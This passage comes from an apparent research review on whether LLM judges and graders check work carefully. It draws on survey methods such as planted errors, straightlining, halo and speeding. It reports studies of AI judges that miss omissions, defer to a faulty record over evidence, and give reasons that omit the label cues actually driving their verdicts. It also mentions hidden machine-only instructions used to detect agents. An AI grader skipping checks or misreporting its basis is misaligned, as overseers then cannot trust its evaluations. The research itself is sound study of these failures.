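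Much smaller models pass too. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on a survey website they had built. In 600 runs, the models passed every attention check on the text and image pages. In half of these runs the agents were free to move on without answering everything, and some models then skipped ordinary questions. They still passed the checks. So a model can leave part of a task undone and look perfectly attentive. (The agents could read the page's underlying code, which lists the questions and permitted answers, so passing may have taken little reasoning.)

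Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests for telling AI agents from people, with 211 participants who took the survey in person as a human baseline. Five tests worked, but the standard attention check did not. The successful tests looked for signs such as unnatural typing, obedience to text that only a machine could see, and answers that hardly any person could give. More than 16 percent of the verified humans failed some of the other tests, and without the baseline a researcher might have taken those failures as a sign of AI.

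Attention checks fail here. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that they were meant for inattentive people, while language models can reliably follow complex instructions. A person who skims may never look at the buried sentence, but a model receives it with the rest of the text and has been trained to follow instructions.

If someone added a line to the ten-claim report telling the grader to begin its verdict with "blue", the grader that opened only two sources would write "blue" and still pass the report. The line tests only whether the grader read the whole report, which it did. To learn whether it opened the seventh source, an experimenter has to make the correct verdict depend on what that source contains. The check for an AI grader therefore has to be a planted error, meaning a known flaw in the otherwise sound work being graded.

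### Planted errors for people and for models

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar test for people who review AI output. It describes a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who see a model's judgment before making their own tend to go along with it, even when it is wrong. The paper suggests slipping deliberately wrong labels into the reviewers' work and rewarding those who object. A reviewer who lets the wrong labels through is probably no longer checking. The paper gives no data on how well this works.

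In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) ran such a test while building a benchmark of engineering problems. Each problem comes from a template, a short program that generates the question and a worked solution. Three experts in each of five branches of engineering reviewed 30 templates mixed with four defective ones, without knowing which were defective. All 15 experts rejected all four in their branch. They had to solve one instance of each template by hand before seeing its solution, so the procedure forced them to do some checking.

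The language models did worse on a related task. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions whose final answers were correct, and four LLM judges labeled at most about a third of them as errors. The contrast with the experts is only suggestive, because the experts reviewed templates, not finished solutions. In a closer comparison from the same project, three LLM judges screened the templates before the experts saw them and passed 147 of 150. A majority of the experts rejected 15 of those 147 in their first round.

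A judge that sees a correct final answer has a reason to stop checking, since the solution seems to have worked. But a judge's failure to report a mistake doesn't by itself show whether it stopped early, didn't know the rules well enough, or noticed the mistake and treated it as minor because the answer was correct.

### Omissions in clinical notes

The most detailed planted-error study of LLM judges, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested whether they detect omissions in medical notes drafted by ambient AI scribes. These scribes turn a recorded consultation into a draft note for the clinician to sign, and developers often have an LLM judge compare the note with the transcript. In three published audits, 54 to 86 percent of the errors in such notes were omissions, meaning the note left out something established in the consultation.

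The researchers first needed notes that they knew to be complete. They could not use existing clinicians' notes as written, because all 98 that were audited against their transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. They therefore extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made flawed copies with one error each. This produced 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks the main statement of a fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In the other 202, it contains an added or altered statement. The main tests used 495 pairs.

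The eight judge designs all used the same model and came from combining three choices. The judge was prompted to check only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered with a yes or no, or with a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower than its clean version, with ties counted as half. Random scoring would get 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

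In practice, a judge sees a single note, with no matched version to compare it with. In this setting, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3 percent of notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two yes-or-no designs flagged 40 to 42 percent of notes with omissions, but also 32 percent of complete notes. A model from a second family showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, although one of its two designs flagged about 20 percent of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4 percent.

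### Remedies that moved the threshold

Fox and colleagues then tried to improve the judges by asking about completeness, using scores and combining eight answers. Each change raised paired discrimination slightly, and all three together raised it from 0.50 to 0.63, but none of them produced a judge that could usefully flag single notes. An automatic optimizer, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, added only 0.004 to the best design on notes not used in the optimization.

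A side test on a different set of medical texts, labeled by physicians, shows what usually happened. The texts contained wrong statements but no omissions. Adding a request to check completeness raised the share of flawed texts the judge flagged from 87.8 to 96.8 percent, but it also raised the share of sound texts flagged from 52.8 to 72.9 percent. The chance that the judge rated a flawed text worse than a sound one hardly changed (0.800 before and 0.811 after), so the request had only lowered the judge's threshold for flagging a text.

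A judge already in commercial use was a partial exception. Its prompt contained a line stating that omissions were not errors, and deleting the line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6 percent, from 13.1 percent with the line deleted, and false alarms stayed at 12.1 percent. Paired discrimination still reached only 0.556.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

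Breaking up the question did help. In the researchers' pipeline, one model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The judge then decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it. On 151 pairs set aside for testing, the pipeline scored 0.786 on omissions, while three runs of the best of the original eight designs scored between 0.531 and 0.649.

Adding a list of facts to an ordinary judge's prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised its result from 0.570 to 0.634. The researchers attribute about a third of their method's total improvement to having a list and the rest to giving a separate verdict on every fact.

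How the pipeline combined the verdicts also mattered. A fuller version graded how serious each fact was. Averaging its verdicts into one score hid most of the omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. At a 2.1 percent false-alarm rate, the average caught 7.6 percent of notes with omissions, while a rule that flagged any note missing a critical fact caught 20.6 percent from the same verdicts. When the average missed an omission, the judge had often already found it, so more checking would not have helped.

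The pipeline works much like the procedure that built the benchmark, so its success could be partly circular. Fox and colleagues answer that a simpler method with its own prompts ranked the pairs about as well. In a blind review of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best original design disagreed, a physician also agreed with the pipeline every time, though the physician was one of the paper's authors.

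Even these improved methods miss most omissions. On the full evaluation set, the rule about critical facts caught 24.6 percent of notes with an omission, with 2.7 percent false alarms. The best alternative caught 36.9 percent, with 6.2 percent false alarms.

### What extra reasoning added

Fox and colleagues ran all eight original designs with reasoning switched off and answers capped at 1,024 tokens, to match the budgets that companies work with. The judges did not choose when to stop, so this was not satisficing, but it is still unclear how much of the problem came from a lack of checking.

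The best alternative prompt came from an earlier run of the optimizer. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one, which took more tokens than the judge had. When the researchers reran it with high reasoning effort and up to 12,000 tokens, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669. As a control, they gave several other prompts the same token limit. The model, the notes and the wording of each prompt stayed fixed, so this comes close to the fixed-model test of whether effort improves discrimination.

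| Prompt | Without reasoning | High reasoning effort | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| List the facts, then check each (the optimizer's prompt) | 0.546 | 0.669 | +0.123 (0.059 to 0.189) |
| Plain prompt asking for one score | 0.570 | 0.670 | +0.101 (0.048 to 0.153) |
| Plain prompt with a list of facts supplied | 0.634 | 0.699 | +0.065 (−0.016 to 0.145) |
| Handwritten prompt about omissions, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 | +0.013 (−0.047 to 0.071) |
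| Pipeline with a separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | – | – |

The plain prompt gained nearly as much as the optimizer's prompt and ended at the same level, so the instruction to list facts can't explain the improvement. Most of it seems to come from the extra room to reason, which is evidence that too little checking caused some of the misses. It didn't cause all of them, since reasoning closed only about half the gap between the plain prompt and the pipeline and barely helped the handwritten prompt.

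To find out whether the judges with the larger limit of 12,000 tokens were stopping early, we would need to know how many tokens they used and which facts they looked up.

### Nothing to point at

Fox and colleagues have a different explanation for why omissions are so hard to catch. A judge can compare a false statement in a note with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to check. They cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models saw an original document and an edited copy side by side and were much better at spotting insertions than deletions. AbsenceBench attributes this difference to the attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to one another and so has nothing to work with where text is missing. Adding placeholders to mark the gaps restored much of the lost performance.

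The evidence favors this explanation for most of the problem. With more reasoning, the judges also got better at finding added and altered content, and the gap between omissions and other errors widened (though the test included only 20 such pairs). If early stopping were the only cause, the gap should have narrowed. The pipeline also beat every single-prompt judge that had a large reasoning budget, although its separate checks used no reasoning.

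The two explanations may overlap. A judge can confirm that a statement in the note is true by finding one passage in the transcript, but to confirm that nothing is missing it has to go through the entire transcript, and the question "is anything missing?" doesn't set a stopping point. A judge that satisfices could decide after a few facts that the note looks thorough, but it can't stop there if it must give a verdict on each of 38 facts. The pipeline's success therefore doesn't rule out early stopping as an explanation, because the pipeline both gives the judge specific facts to check and removes its choice of when to stop.

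Physicians do not seem to have the same weakness with omissions. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, reviewing physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions and about the same share of planted factual errors. The task was different, and Fox and colleagues treat the comparison as only indicative.

### A record that seems to settle the question

A planted-error test can measure early stopping more directly if the grader can take a shortcut. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. They used the numbered documents that define internet standards, whose publisher records which ones have been replaced. From 48 replacements, they wrote answers that cited the old document after it had been replaced. They showed the judge the titles, dates and abstracts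 of both documents, but removed any sentence stating that one had replaced the other.

In some conditions the judge also received a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so for 24 of the wrong answers it listed the outdated document as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
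|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer errors with the record than without it, and in most of the missed cases it reported no problem at all. The drop recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, and when the line stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true.

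This looks a lot like satisficing. The judges had the evidence in every condition and could usually draw the right conclusion from the documents alone. The record contained an answer that seemed good enough, and they apparently stopped there. When they had reason to doubt the record, three of the four went back to catching about as many errors as before.

But a judge could also examine the documents, find that one seems to replace the other, and still follow the record. To explore this, Shah and colleagues added an option to report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had often detected the problem and passed the answer anyway, which is a different failure from stopping early. The other judges used the option three times or fewer, which leaves their behavior unexplained. The researchers do not claim to know why the judges followed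 the record.

Following the record also helped most of the judges avoid false alarms. As a control, the researchers included 48 answers citing an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. From the documents alone, the judges each wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of these answers. With the record, three of the four flagged none. The warnings that led GPT-5.5 and Gemini to catch errors again also led them to raise false alarms again. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing one against the other.

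### Scoring the reason for a flag

Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced. They also included answers that correctly cited the old document as of a date when it was still current. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every citation of an old document, whatever the date, so a test with only wrong answers would have given it a nearly perfect score.

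Requiring the right reason made little difference to the number of errors the stronger judges caught, but it mattered far more on correct answers. Working from the documents alone, Claude objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the new document, but never claimed that the document was out of date. Counting any objection as a false alarm would have made Claude look much worse at this task than it was.

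A correct reason is also better evidence than a correct verdict that the grader did the check. In the ten-claim report, a grader might reach the right verdict by rejecting the work for its writing style, without ever opening the seventh source. A grader that quotes the passage contradicting the claim must have opened that source.

### Planted and natural errors

A grader's score on planted errors may not predict its performance on real ones. Fox and colleagues ran two of their improved methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, of which 87 had an omission that an earlier review had confirmed. At the original thresholds, the pipeline's detection rate roughly doubled to 51.7 percent, but its false alarm rate rose from 2.7 to 22.4 percent. The optimizer's prompt detected 85.1 percent of the omissions, with a false alarm rate of 44.2 percent. Real notes are incomplete in many small ways, while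 each test note had a single planted omission. Some of the false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review missed.

Planted errors can also be easier to find than other errors. The best of the eight designs had a paired discrimination of 0.94 on statements the researchers had added or altered, but 0.83 on the errors in the texts that physicians had labeled.

It can even be unclear whether a planted flaw is a flaw. In 57 of the omission pairs, the fact was removed from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. Nearly every method did no better than chance on these pairs, and extra reasoning did not help. Fox and colleagues argue that the omission still matters because the remaining mention is usually under another heading, where a reader might miss it. But a judge that found the fact there could reasonably pass the note.

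One way around these problems is to use errors already in the data. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, did this with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, which benchmarks use to test whether a language model prefers the acceptable sentence. About 20 people had judged each of the 348 pairs in an English set. For 19 pairs (5.5 percent), at most half of the judges chose the sentence that the benchmark labeled acceptable.

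A panel of three LLMs flagged only 1.7 percent of the pairs and found about 11 percent of the doubtful labels, while a single human judge found 47 percent. The panel still agreed with the human majority on 94.9 percent of all pairs, slightly more often than a group of five people did. A validator that accepted every label without reading the sentences would have agreed on roughly 94.5 percent. When doubtful labels are this rare, overall agreement is almost useless for judging whether a grader is looking for them.

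The panel's misses probably have more to do with the models' preferences than with a lack of effort, since the models had no sources to open and only two short sentences to compare. Tang and Qu also found that the pairs an LLM validator wrongly flagged were unusually hard for other language models, so the validators seem to share the preferences of the models under test. The English figures are rough because there were only 19 doubtful pairs. In a larger set in Quebec French, the panel found 39 percent of the doubtful labels and a single person found 50 percent.

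Natural errors are more realistic, but someone has to find them first, and identifying the 19 doubtful pairs took about 7,000 human judgments. Planted errors are easy to produce and are known to be errors, but they change the error rate. In the clinical evaluation set, notes with omissions outnumbered complete notes by 293 to 112. A grader that treats flaws as rare may behave differently in such a test than in use. If it also gets feedback on the planted errors, it may learn to look for that kind of error in particular, as the human observers did in Becker's study of probe trials.

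Missing an error of either kind doesn't by itself show whether the grader made too little effort or lacked the ability to catch it. One way to tell is to follow each miss with a closed check, a yes-or-no question about the missed item. The grader that passed the ten-claim report could be told to open the seventh source and say whether it supports the claim. If it answers incorrectly, more checking of the same kind would not have helped. If it answers correctly, it was able to judge the claim, and early stopping becomes a more likely explanation for the miss. A correct answer doesn't quite prove early stopping, because the question also told the grader where to look. A grader that can recognize a contradiction in one source might still fail to find it among a hundred, however long it searched.

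## Straightlining and other patterns in scores

Tests with planted errors need someone who knows the right answers. Survey researchers also look for carelessness by checking the answers alone for patterns that a person who considered each question would rarely produce. Anyone can apply the same checks to an LLM judge's scores without knowing which are right.

### Measuring straightlining

*Careless responding detection revisited* explains that careless respondents often repeat one option or stay with two neighboring ones, which takes the least cursor or pencil movement. In *Straightlining*, Kim, Dykema and colleagues (2019) use "straightlining" for nearly identical answers as well as identical ones, and note that researchers have no standard way to measure it.

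The simplest measure is whether every answer in the set is the same. The long string index is the length of the longest run of identical answers. A third measure is the standard deviation of one person's answers, which is zero if they never vary. These measures can give different results, as in the invented scores below, where four judges rate an essay from 1 to 5 on eight criteria.

| Judge | Scores | All identical? | Longest run | Standard deviation |
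|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| B | 4 3 4 3 4 3 4 3 | No | 1 | 0.53 |
| C | 2 2 2 2 5 5 5 5 | No | 4 | 1.60 |
| D | 4 2 5 3 4 1 5 4 | No | 1 | 1.41 |

Judge B's mean is 3.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the squared deviations add up to 2. Dividing by seven (one less than the number of scores) and taking the square root gives 0.53. B looks as varied as D when measured by longest run, but the standard deviation shows that B's scores differ very little. C has the largest spread but used only two scores, each in one unbroken block. D looks fine on both indices but could still have picked numbers at random.

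Researchers also disagree about cut-offs. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* cites one proposal to flag any run of more than seven identical answers, and adds that very high variability can also indicate carelessness. In *More than just noise*, the longest run averaged about 15 for respondents who failed an instructed-answer item and about 9 for those who passed. A cut-off of seven would have flagged a typical attentive respondent in that survey.

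### Why honest respondents straightline

A student who has never been bullied should answer "never" to every question about bullying. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, call this valid straightlining, and show that better questions produce more of it. In their model, a careful respondent's private answer to a question is

X* = λη + ε

Here η is the person's true position, λ is how strongly the question reflects it, and ε is random error. The person reports the response category that X* falls into. If every question has the same λ and there is no error, a person's private answers are all identical, and so are the reported ones.

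Reuning and Plutzer simulated 1,000 careful respondents answering five questions about life satisfaction, modeled on a large American survey of older people. About 7.3 percent straightlined, giving the same answer to all five. When the questions reflected respondents' true satisfaction more strongly and with less error, the share rose to 16.3 percent. The share in the real survey was 16.4 percent, so a researcher who deleted the straightliners might have deleted mostly careful people. In the simulation, deleting straightliners shrank the estimated effect of discrimination on life satisfaction by 13 to 24 percent.

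Reverse-worded questions help because they make honest answers vary. A satisfied person who agrees with "my life is close to ideal" has to disagree with "I would change most things about my life". Reversing one of the five questions cut valid straightlining in the simulation from 7.3 to 0.14 percent. Reversing questions doesn't help with people whose honest position is in the middle, since they can consistently answer "neither agree nor disagree" to both wordings.

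### Judges that always give full marks

Grading rubrics seldom contain reversed criteria, and good work should score highly on every criterion, so constant scores from a judge are hard to interpret.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five LLM judges to score an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The researchers made six versions of the coach by training two small models on three amounts of data each, and collected 200 responses from each version. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave every response from four of the versions full marks for following instructions.

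By the survey indices this is perfect straightlining, but the identical scores were probably deserved. Only the other two versions had responses cut off by the length limit, and most of those ended in repeated, unrelated or made-up text. GPT-6.1 Sol's average score for following instructions was 0.71 on the 35 cut-off responses and 0.99 on the complete responses from the same two versions. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the strictest of the five judges on correctness.

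Granite-4.2-30B, an open model from IBM, looks worse. It rated the cut-off responses 0.98 for relevance and the complete ones 0.99, while the other four judges lowered their relevance scores by 0.37 to 0.55. Its correctness scores did not change either. The cut-off responses worked like reverse-worded survey items, because a judge that read them properly had to change its answer. We can't tell from these scores whether Granite read carelessly or could not recognize the problem.

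### Halo in essay scores

Halo is the tendency for a judge's overall impression of an essay to influence its scores on criteria that it should assess separately. The judge's scores can vary from essay to essay and still reflect only one opinion about each.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four LLM judges to compare chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between scores was above 0.93. But the overall verdicts did not follow closely from the criterion scores. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, those scores left about 71 percent of the variation in verdicts unexplained with reasoning on, and 87 to 91 percent with reasoning off.

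High correlations alone don't establish halo, because a correct answer may really be more complete too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) addresses this by first estimating how good each essay is. Its pre-registered audit covered 12 judges from four providers and 2,377 student essays, 1,400 in English and 977 in Portuguese. The Portuguese essays were practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, where graders score essays from 0 to 200 on each of five competencies. Each judge scored every essay three times, except for one judge that became unavailable before the English essays.

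The audit uses a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners:

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ<sub>k</sub>

The left side is the log odds that an essay gets score category k rather than the one below. They rise with the essay's quality (θ) and fall with the judge's severity (α) and the competency's difficulty (δ). The term ρ allows for differences between repeated scorings, and τ<sub>k</sub> for how hard it is to reach category k.

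The model predicts a score for every essay, judge and competency, and the residual is the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. If a judge's residuals rise and fall together like this across hundreds of essays, a general impression is probably driving them. Sunkavalli measured this halo by correlating the residuals for every pair of competencies and averaging the correlations. On the Portuguese essays, the 12 judges had a mean halo of .264, ranging from .15 for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

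### No credible excess over trained raters

The audit found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained human raters. In its planned comparison, the judges' mean halo exceeded the human mean of .148 by .116, just over the pre-registered margin of .10. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays, while the human raters had scored two of the English essay sets on different criteria.

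Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and put all the scores into one model for each set.

| Comparison | Halo of LLM judges | Halo of trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria (planned) | .15 to .49, mean .264 | .00 to .07 on set 7, .26 on set 8 |
| Same essays and traits, set 7 | .07 to .36, median .19 | .36 and .47 |
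| Same essays and traits, set 8 | .27 to .58, median .37 | .53 and .59 |

On each set, no judge showed more halo than whichever of the two people showed more. Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the planned result, and considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the matched comparison with a registered plan.

These results also aren't enough to conclude that people are worse. Adding the AI judges to the statistical model raised the halo estimates for the same human raters from between .00 and .26 to between .36 and .59. This may be because the 11 judges outweigh the two people in the estimate of each essay's quality, so where people as a group rate an essay differently from the AI judges, the difference counts as halo in the human scores.

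In another exploratory test, six cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call. Their median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six showed less halo. About half the halo therefore seems to come from producing all the scores together, where a judge can match each new score to those it has already written. Feuer and colleagues also found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably, though the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

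Sunkavalli capped every reply at 100 tokens and asked only for scores, so the halo in this audit can't count as satisficing. The halo does show that five scores may amount to much less than five separate assessments. A judge that stopped after forming a first impression would produce the same pattern.

### Agreeing with everything and choosing what comes first

Krosnick expected satisficing respondents to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Resquin*, a tutorial on survey quality by Kraemer, Eser and colleagues, measures this by counting the answers above the midpoint of an agree-disagree scale. The count has the same weakness as the straightlining indices, since some people really do agree with every statement. Survey methodologists mostly analyze such indicators in terms of satisficing, while psychologists draw on other concepts, according to Piesch and Keusch's *Assessing response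 quality in surveys* (2025).

For an LLM judge, the equivalent is marking checklist items as satisfied when they are not. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured this with short science answers assembled from known parts, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4 percent of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present. It made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, and 84 of them were wrong acceptances.

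In one case the judge credited an answer about refrigerators with saying that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve. The answer mentioned expansion but no valve. The judge did reject another item in the same answer, where a sentence on the right topic had the direction of heat flow backwards, so it wasn't saying yes to everything. It may have filled the gap with what a knowledgeable writer probably meant.

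The position of the errors doesn't suggest fading effort either. A tiring respondent gets worse towards the end of a list, but Haiku's error rate was 14.4 percent on the first item and 4.7 percent overall. (Each question had its own checklist, so the first items may just have been harder.)

Krosnick also predicted that satisficing respondents take the first acceptable option. Researchers test this by giving different people the options in different orders and checking whether people choose an option more often when it appears earlier. An experimenter can test a judge that compares two answers by showing it the same pair in both orders. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which LLM judges favored the answer shown first.

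A preference for the first answer could come from stopping early, or from the way models process text in order, as Li suggested for annotators. If the judge accepts the first good-enough answer, it should strongly favor the first position when both answers are good, and hardly at all when the first is plainly bad. If the preference comes from processing order, it should not depend on whether the first answer is good enough. Swapping the order and averaging the verdicts would hide both effects without making the judge read more.

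### Labels that shift verdicts

Marioriyad and colleagues tested whether judges rely on labels that don't describe a text's content. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and added a one-sentence label to each text, such as that it was written in 1950 or 2025. They then swapped the labels and changed nothing else. The six judges, all older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason.

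The reported shift is how much more often a judge chose the first text when it carried one label than when it carried the other. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the number of verdicts that changed can be larger than the shift. If swapping the labels on 100 pairs of texts makes 40 verdicts follow the "2025" label and 10 follow the "1950" label, 50 verdicts changed but the shift is 30 points.

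The date label shifted every judge's verdicts towards the text labelled as newer. On the stories, the shift ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Labels saying whether a person or a language model wrote the text shifted verdicts towards the text labelled as human, by 7 to 45 points on the stories. An "expert" label affected GPT-4o more than a "human" label did.

The written reasons almost never mentioned these cues. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date, and no judge mentioned the human or machine label in more than 2 percent of its reasons. The main exceptions were on the factual questions, where Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46 percent of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57 percent, but both still had large shifts.

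The reasons can also lead a reader to suspect a bias that hardly exists. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned labels about the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. A reader who relied on the reasons would also have missed several real biases.

This could be low effort or plain bias, and some of the evidence fits low effort. The average shift was larger on stories (about 23 points) than on factual answers (about 18), and a judge has more reason to use a label as a substitute when quality is hard to assess. Krosnick's formula also predicts more satisficing on harder tasks.

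Date, education and age labels had large effects on the judges, while gender and ethnicity labels had small and inconsistent ones. This looks more like a learned belief about which labels go with better writing than like satisficing. A judge could read both stories to the end and still mark one down for being "written in 1950". For a factual question, the date might be relevant, since an answer from 1950 could be outdated.

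The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the judges' effort never varied. The answer format also put the choice before the reason, so a judge that followed it chose before explaining. If judges rely on the label instead of reading the texts, the label's effect should shrink when they examine the texts more closely before choosing.

### Why consistency is poor evidence of care

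A developer who worries about careless grading may run the judge again and see whether the scores hold. Sunkavalli measured this with a dependability coefficient:

φ(k) = σ²<sub>essay</sub> ÷ (σ²<sub>essay</sub> + σ²<sub>repeat</sub>/k)

The numerator measures how much essays differ, σ²<sub>repeat</sub> measures how much a judge's score for one essay varies between runs, and k is the number of runs averaged. With the audit's overall figures for the Portuguese essays (13,716 and 1,877), one run gives 0.88 and averaging three gives 0.96. Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two.

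The judges were much less accurate than this suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among those that needed only one run, but on a 1,000-point scale it scored essays an average of 189 points below the human reference scores. Even with three runs averaged, its typical error was 243 points. More runs only give a more precise estimate of the same low score. On one of the four sets of English essays, the best judge's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained raters, and on the other three it was larger.

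When Sunkavalli set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, between 38 and 100 percent of the variation between runs disappeared. A judge at that setting may give an essay exactly the same score every time, whether or not it read the essay properly.

Researchers also borrow coefficients that need only one run. KR-20, which is meant for yes-or-no test items, measures how well the items agree with one another:

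KR-20 = K/(K−1) × [1 − Σ p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>) ÷ s²]

K is the number of items, p<sub>j</sub> is the share of answers that pass item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. Zhu computed the statistic for Claude Haiku's verdicts on the science answers and got 0.5223. The error-free verdicts gave 0.5231, so a value of 0.52 here doesn't show that the judge is mediocre.

The coefficient depends heavily on how much the graded answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.7 percent had a coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 as those differences varied. A judge that was wrong 20 percent of the time could have the same coefficient as one that was wrong 10 percent of the time if the less accurate judge graded a more varied set.

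Careless grading can raise the coefficient. Suppose a judge checks only the first of ten items and copies that verdict to the other nine, and half the answers pass the first item. Every total is then 0 or 10, so s² is 25, and the sum of p<sub>j</sub>(1 − p<sub>j</sub>) is 2.5. KR-20 is 10/9 × 0.9 = 1, its maximum. The effect was milder in Zhu's data, where Haiku's errors clustered within answers and questions. This raised its coefficient to 0.522 from the 0.470 that scattered errors would have given on average. Reuning and Plutzer note that straightlining, automatic agreement and order effects can also inflate reliability in surveys.

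Zhu concludes that a claim about a judge needs either known correct verdicts or a test that varies the judge's instructions. Varying the instructions shows only how much the verdicts depend on the wording, so measuring accuracy still requires known correct verdicts. DeShong and colleagues point out that agreement between different judges can't replace them either.

### Looking for inattention without known answers

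According to *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, survey researchers have three broad ways to find careless respondents from their answers alone: looking for unusual combinations of answers, answers that are too uniform, and answers that contradict each other. Each method catches one kind of carelessness, so researchers generally recommend using several together.

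Newer methods learn from the data what a normal set of answers looks like. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) tests two of them on nine surveys. The first, an autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses each person's answers and tries to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error marks the person as suspicious. The second, a Chow-Liu tree, links each question to a closely related one and calculates how probable a person's whole set of answers is. Neither method takes the attention checks as input. The paper uses them only afterwards, to measure how well the methods worked.

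Detection accuracy varied widely between surveys. In a survey of political attitudes, the tree gave a randomly chosen inattentive person a more suspicious score than an attentive one 80 percent of the time. In a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, the figure was 52 or 53 percent for three of the four attention checks, barely better than chance. Detection was not reliably better in bigger surveys. It was better where the model could more accurately predict people's answers from their other answers (a correlation of 0.69, though across only nine surveys). It also depended on how clearly the attention checks identified inattentive people.

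These methods need overlapping questions, so that a careless answer can contradict another answer. A grading rubric could include them by asking about the same property twice, once in reverse. The methods also assume that most respondents are paying attention. Ignoring the worst-fitting 10 to 15 percent of people during training made the autoencoder better at detecting inattentive respondents, because it no longer learned to reproduce their answers.

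That assumption is doubtful for LLM judges. If a thousand copies of one model all skip the same check, a judge that did the check would look like the anomaly. The halo effect is also a problem, because a judge that derives every score from one impression gives unusually coherent answers.

Reversed questions also wouldn't catch the grader that opened two of the ten sources, because its wrong answers would be consistent with each other. It would answer yes when asked whether every claim has support, and no when asked whether any source contradicts a claim.

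## Speeding and experiments on reasoning effort

Scores alone won't expose a grader that skips checks but answers consistently. Survey researchers can also look at how long people spend on each question, which online questionnaires record.

### Speeding in surveys

To detect speeding, a researcher has to decide how fast is too fast for careful reading. One way is to multiply the number of words in a question by a minimum reading time per word. At 0.3 seconds per word, a 40-word question has a cut-off of 12 seconds. Another way is to flag anyone who takes less than, say, half the median time. If the median for that question is 20 seconds, an answer after 11 seconds is speeding by the first rule but not by the second.

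Neither rule distinguishes careless answers from quick honest ones, since someone who has already thought about a question can answer it sooner than someone new to it. People also change pace during a survey. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents*, found that individual behavior varied considerably within each of nine online surveys, so they looked for speeding on single pages as well as over whole questionnaires.

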